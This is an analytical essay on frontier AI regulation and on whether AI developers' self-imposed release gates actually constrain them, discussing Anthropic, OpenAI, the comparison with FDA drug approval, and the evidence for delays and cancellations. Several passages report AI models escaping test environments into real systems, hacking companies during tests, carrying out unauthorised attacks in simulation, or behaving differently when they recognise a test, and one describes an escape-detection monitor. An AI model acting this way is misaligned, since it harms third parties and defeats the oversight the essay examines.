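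Critics also say that Anthropic would profit from the law it wants. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside auditors would belong to a network of people tied to the company and its funders. METR doesn't fit that description well, since it refuses payment from developers and donations from their staff. But the law shouldn't rely on the scruples of one non-profit. If the government licensed the auditors, assigned them to companies and paid them from a common levy, the personal connections of Anthropic's founders wouldn't matter much. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public.

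In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asks why the head of a leading company should set the terms. This objection is a better argument for legislation than against it, because without legislation companies would keep setting their own terms.

Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, to give American developers time to be careful. If Chinese developers are a few months behind, the US could still lose its lead during a long delay, so Amodei's plan depends on either effective controls or an agreement with China.

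Other critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in it would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Arithmetic partly supports him. If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping to develop the next, and training took no time, a company could still produce about four generations a year. With a 60-day wait, it could produce six. The rule would prevent the most extreme pace, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold of a new generation about every four weeks, but only the fifth principle could limit how large each step is.

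Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Dario Amodei's belief that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If these critics are right, approving the most capable models would do more harm than good, because it would reassure people without good evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

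Anthropic's lobbying has made some supporters of regulation suspicious. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Imminence would be very hard to prove before a launch, since the harm would depend on what unknown users did later. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it. Bullock calls Amodei's essay very good but wants to judge the company by the bills it supports.

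The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly, but Trump could veto it.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can refuse approval. Before giving an experimental drug to people, the company must also submit its plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Amodei's proposal to cover training and internal use has a similar logic, because the testing itself can do harm.

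A regulator could approve a frontier model for hospitals and security teams without approving it for everyone. Some drugs are similarly restricted to prescription use because they are safe only for patients whom a doctor has examined. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Mythos 5, which it gives only to users it has vetted.

AI evaluations cannot provide the same kind of evidence as drug trials. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but a developer can update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. The FDA also judges a drug for a particular condition, whereas people use a general-purpose model for millions of tasks. Drug trials help predict what will happen after launch because the volunteers resemble future patients. AI evaluators cannot recruit a representative sample of the terrorists who might misuse a model, and the model may behave differently because it recognises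 the test.

AI also differs from drugs in whom it can harm. Most side effects of a drug fall on patients who chose to take it and may accept a risk in return for a cure, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model harms people who never used the model. Aviation is closer in this respect, since a plane crash can harm people who weren't on board. Amodei has pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow, according to The Decoder. But aircraft inspectors rely on well-understood physics, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

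Drug law offers a lesson about deadlines. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before a drug could be sold.

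One proposal for AI resembles the older rule. It would require evaluation by the Center before release, but the Center couldn't block a model, and the developer could launch if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center has enough staff to keep up.

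If five companies each released six models a year, the Center would have 30 to evaluate. Two teams that each needed 30 working days per model could finish about 17, so 13 would be released without a completed evaluation. If the law instead required approval before release, those 13 would have to wait, including any that were harmless or useful for defence. On $10 million a year, the Center would have trouble running either system well.

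## Whether announced gates are substantive or cosmetic

Since no American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release, the public depends largely on gates that developers impose on themselves. A gate is substantive if it sometimes stops or delays a model that the developer would otherwise have released, and cosmetic if the developer would have made the same decisions without it. Outsiders can't see what a company would have done without its gate, so they have to judge from how the gate is designed and what has happened when a model reached it.

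### Six tests of a substantive gate

The more of these tests a gate passes, the more likely it is to be substantive:

1. The developer fixed the criterion before seeing the result.
2. The developer stated in advance what happens if the model fails.
3. Whoever judges the result does not gain from the release.
4. Outsiders can check the result and the decision.
5. The developer records any exceptions.
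6. The gate has stopped something the developer wanted to ship.

A developer might promise to hold back any model that takes over more than 2 of 50 simulated power stations, then find that its new model takes over 5. If it wrote down the limit before the test, it has to hold the model back or openly break its rule; otherwise, it can decide that 5 is acceptable. A judge whose bonus depends on the launch may find that three of the takeovers were too unrealistic to count, which would bring the model within the limit, but outsiders with the test records could challenge that finding. If the developer gives the model to one government client anyway, recording each such exception lets people see how often this happens.

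The tests can partly stand in for one another. For example, a self-interested judge does less damage if outsiders can rerun the evaluation. But a developer could pass the first five tests with a limit so lax that no model would ever exceed it, such as 49 of the 50 stations, so the record of actual stops matters too. That record isn't enough by itself, because if a company cancels a launch on its chief executive's instinct, nobody can predict what it will do next time.

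### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics argue that a company can't bind itself with a gate it controls. The argument has five premises:

- Developers write the criterion.
- Developers measure the model against it.
- Developers judge whether the model has passed.
- Developers can revise the criterion.
- Developers bear the cost if the model fails.

The sceptic concludes that the criterion does not constrain them.

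Developers write most release criteria themselves, although China's regulator sets numerical pass marks. A self-written rule can still bind a company if someone else can enforce it, as California can under SB 53. But the threat of enforcement gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague.

The premise about measurement is the weakest of the five. UK AISI, not OpenAI, found GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. Developers still decide which outsiders get access before release and for how long, so they have a good deal of influence over what those outsiders can find.

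The sceptic is mostly right about who judges. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, Anthropic's founders jointly vote a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Together with employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders are among the people who gain most from a successful launch. The arrangement protects them from outside shareholders who want to launch sooner, which leaves them free to be careful but doesn't require it.

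Some controls take effect without an executive having to decide under pressure whether to apply them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a system that scans a model's actions during tests. If something looks like an attempt to escape, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. But engineers still choose what the system looks for, and automatic controls can fail, as OpenAI's shutdown did in September.

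Companies can revise their criteria. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the promise included "warning sign evaluations" as well as capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy contained high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed evaluations.

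A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. That revision came seven months before the model, so Anthropic didn't rewrite the rule after seeing a bad result. But Anthropic recorded the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history and didn't flag it in the main history, so someone relying on the original promise could easily have missed its removal.

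Safety measures can hurt a developer's business, but so can letting a badly controlled model act. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and California is now suing the company.

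Even if all five premises were true, the sceptic's conclusion wouldn't follow. Someone who sets her own spending limit, keeps her own accounts and can raise the limit at any time may still stick to it. OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't. The premises do support a narrower conclusion, that a gate constrains a developer only as far as the developer wants it to, or as far as breaking it would be noticeable and damaging to the developer. That is a serious weakness, because a company's wishes can change when a rival pulls ahead.

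### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept a promise to publish a safety report with each major model. In 2025 three leading developers released models without one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

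A company that publishes its report late may still have finished its tests before the launch. But customers have to decide whether to trust a model when it comes out, and critics can't object to a release decision whose evidence they haven't seen. Google and OpenAI also justified the gaps with labels they applied themselves. If a company can call a widely used model "experimental" or "not frontier", it can exempt the model from its rule without recording an exception.

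Companies were also slow to disclose some incidents in 2026. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's October prospectus described test failures in which four models escaped their testing environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes these failures as previously undisclosed. A newspaper and securities law thus brought out information that voluntary reporting had omitted or only partly disclosed.

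Independent groups have tried to score companies' promises more systematically. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to grade 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House. The average score was just over half, and 11 of the 16 got zero for protecting model weights, which could mean that their security was poor or that they hadn't disclosed it. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found gaps in companies' thresholds, audits and decision-making authority. It is more useful for judging how a gate is designed, because a grader can see from a published rule that it has no pass mark. Whether the rule has ever changed a decision is much harder to score, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

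### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the warnings serve a commercial purpose. An AI company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. The warnings could also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

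The newsletter techtrenches.dev cites the timing of announcements and events to support the advertising charge. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 10 days later. He announced the training delay on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The newsletter admits that it can't prove anyone timed these events deliberately.

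The coincidence is weak evidence because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. Between the two essays, it released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and listed its shares. Of the 80 days in that period, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have been close to one too.

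The evidence of commercial pressure is better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said, a week after the September essay, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra. That fits poorly with a call to slow down, but a company can time a launch to answer a rival and still require the model to pass its safety tests first. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic would have held Opus 5.5 back after a bad result.

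Warnings about AI's dangers can also hurt the company that issues them. The Next Web, in a timeline of Anthropic's first half of 2026, argues that no company has had its warnings turned against it so brutally. The government suspended Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, which Anthropic's own warnings made sound more alarming. Anthropic also toned down the danger when it addressed investors, and thezvi thinks its prospectus plays down both the risks and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Softening the warnings there would be odd if they were mainly a pitch to investors, though companies also write prospectuses cautiously because investors can sue over them.

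Albergotti concludes that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom he quotes, agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company makes building dangerous AI look acceptable. People who sincerely fear a disaster can still set a gate that doesn't work, by writing a vague rule and giving themselves the benefit of the doubt.

The charge of entrenching incumbents is more plausible for the laws that companies lobby for than for voluntary gates, which burden only the company that adopts them. But techtrenches.dev reports that under the leaked October draft that Anthropic had promoted, the Commerce Department would have needed to show a judge an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That standard would rarely stop anyone, so it would do little to shut out small rivals.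 The draft is better evidence that Anthropic was asking legislators for weaker limits than its chief executive soon supported in public.

### Anthropic's unseen schedule

The most common reply to the sceptics is that companies have given up money for safety. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. He has also said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Such a delay is good evidence of sincerity if a company that cared only about profit wouldn't have accepted it.

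It is hard to tell whether the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run was substantive, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so Anthropic moved the start from November to January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether this might be "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have changed little about Anthropic's plans.

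The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's prospectus, which disclosed it five weeks before the essay. Even techtrenches.dev, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts this evidence because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. This is a fair point about publicity, but both descriptions can be true, and the earlier filing makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay.

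The two accounts differ more on the reason for the delay. The filing cited protection against theft, and the essay added alignment. A company with no interest in public safety would also want to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable product, so the security part of the delay reveals little about Anthropic's motives. The alignment part would reveal more, but Anthropic hasn't said how much of the six weeks was due to alignment.

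The share price is also weak evidence of whether the gate is substantive. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which might suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it regardless of the essay.

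Moving staff is harder to fake, because hundreds of employees would know if the moves hadn't happened. Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The 100 or more technical staff now moving to safety work include several of the most senior people who make the company's models more capable (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

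Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the delay as cover to race ahead. That is plausible if the company lied outright, such as by secretly starting the run in November, but less so if it only exaggerated. If the November date had always been optimistic, few engineers would risk their jobs to say so, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidentiality. A third commenter, Afterimage, doubted that Anthropic would fake a pause for such small gains, unless superintelligence was only months away. On that view, a genuine delay now is weak evidence of what the company would do later, when it had more to gain from cheating.

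### How much one cancelled launch proves

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the month before its planned launch. Whether one cancellation shows that a company's gate is substantive depends partly on how many other models passed through it.

Imagine that a substantive gate stops 10% of the releases that reach it and a cosmetic one stops 2%, perhaps because the company occasionally wants good publicity. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats each release as independent. The chance of exactly k stops in 20 releases is then

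P(k) = C(20, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(20 − k)

where r is the rate at which the gate stops releases, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 it stops.

| Stops in 20 releases | Chance with a substantive gate | Chance with a cosmetic gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 67% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.6% |

One cancellation is about equally likely whether the gate is substantive or cosmetic, so it doesn't help an observer tell which it is. No cancellations would favour the cosmetic gate by more than five to one, and three would favour the substantive one by about 30 to one. A single cancellation does rule out the view that a company never stops anything, but a second or third would be much more informative.

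It is hard to judge a gate by how many releases it has stopped. A good gate may stop few models because engineers know what it requires and fix problems before the final test. Some stops also stay private. The public learned only through testimony that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had twice formally requested delays. A company could also cite safety when it drops a launch because of weak sales prospects, so a stop is better evidence that the gate is substantive if the model was otherwise ready and likely to earn money.

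### Three decisions against the six tests

| Test | GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled | Claude Mythos Preview, withheld | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed first | Not shown. OpenAI referred to a bar but published no scores or pass mark | No. Anthropic's policy did not cover cyberattacks | Not shown. Anthropic has not published its new standard |
| Consequence stated in advance | Unclear. No published threshold covers honesty or staying within limits | No | Partly. Anthropic will extend the delay if dissatisfied in January |
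| Judge does not gain | No sign of an independent judge | No | No |
| Outsiders can check | No | Partly. UK AISI tested the model and published results | Barely. The prospectus supports the delay but not the dates |
| Exceptions recorded | None published | Mostly. Anthropic named the launch partners and counted the other organisations | None published |
| Stopped something the developer wanted | Yes, an October launch | Yes, a general release | Partly. It postponed a training run, by Anthropic's account |

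GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company giving up a planned product, but an outsider can't predict whether a slightly more honest model would pass.

The decision on Mythos Preview is better documented. AISI's tests gave people outside Anthropic good reason to believe that the model was unusually skilled at hacking, and the partners could confirm that it found serious flaws. The restriction was imperfect, since an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to techtrenches.dev. The restriction was also improvised, so it is better evidence of the judgement of the people in charge that April than of any rule that would bind their successors.

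The evidence for the training delay is the weakest of the three, but Anthropic can still strengthen it. METR already works inside the company. Before January, Anthropic could show METR the original schedule and write down the security and alignment conditions it wants to meet before training begins. METR could then report whether the November date was genuine and whether Anthropic met its conditions before starting the run, without revealing anything useful to a thief.
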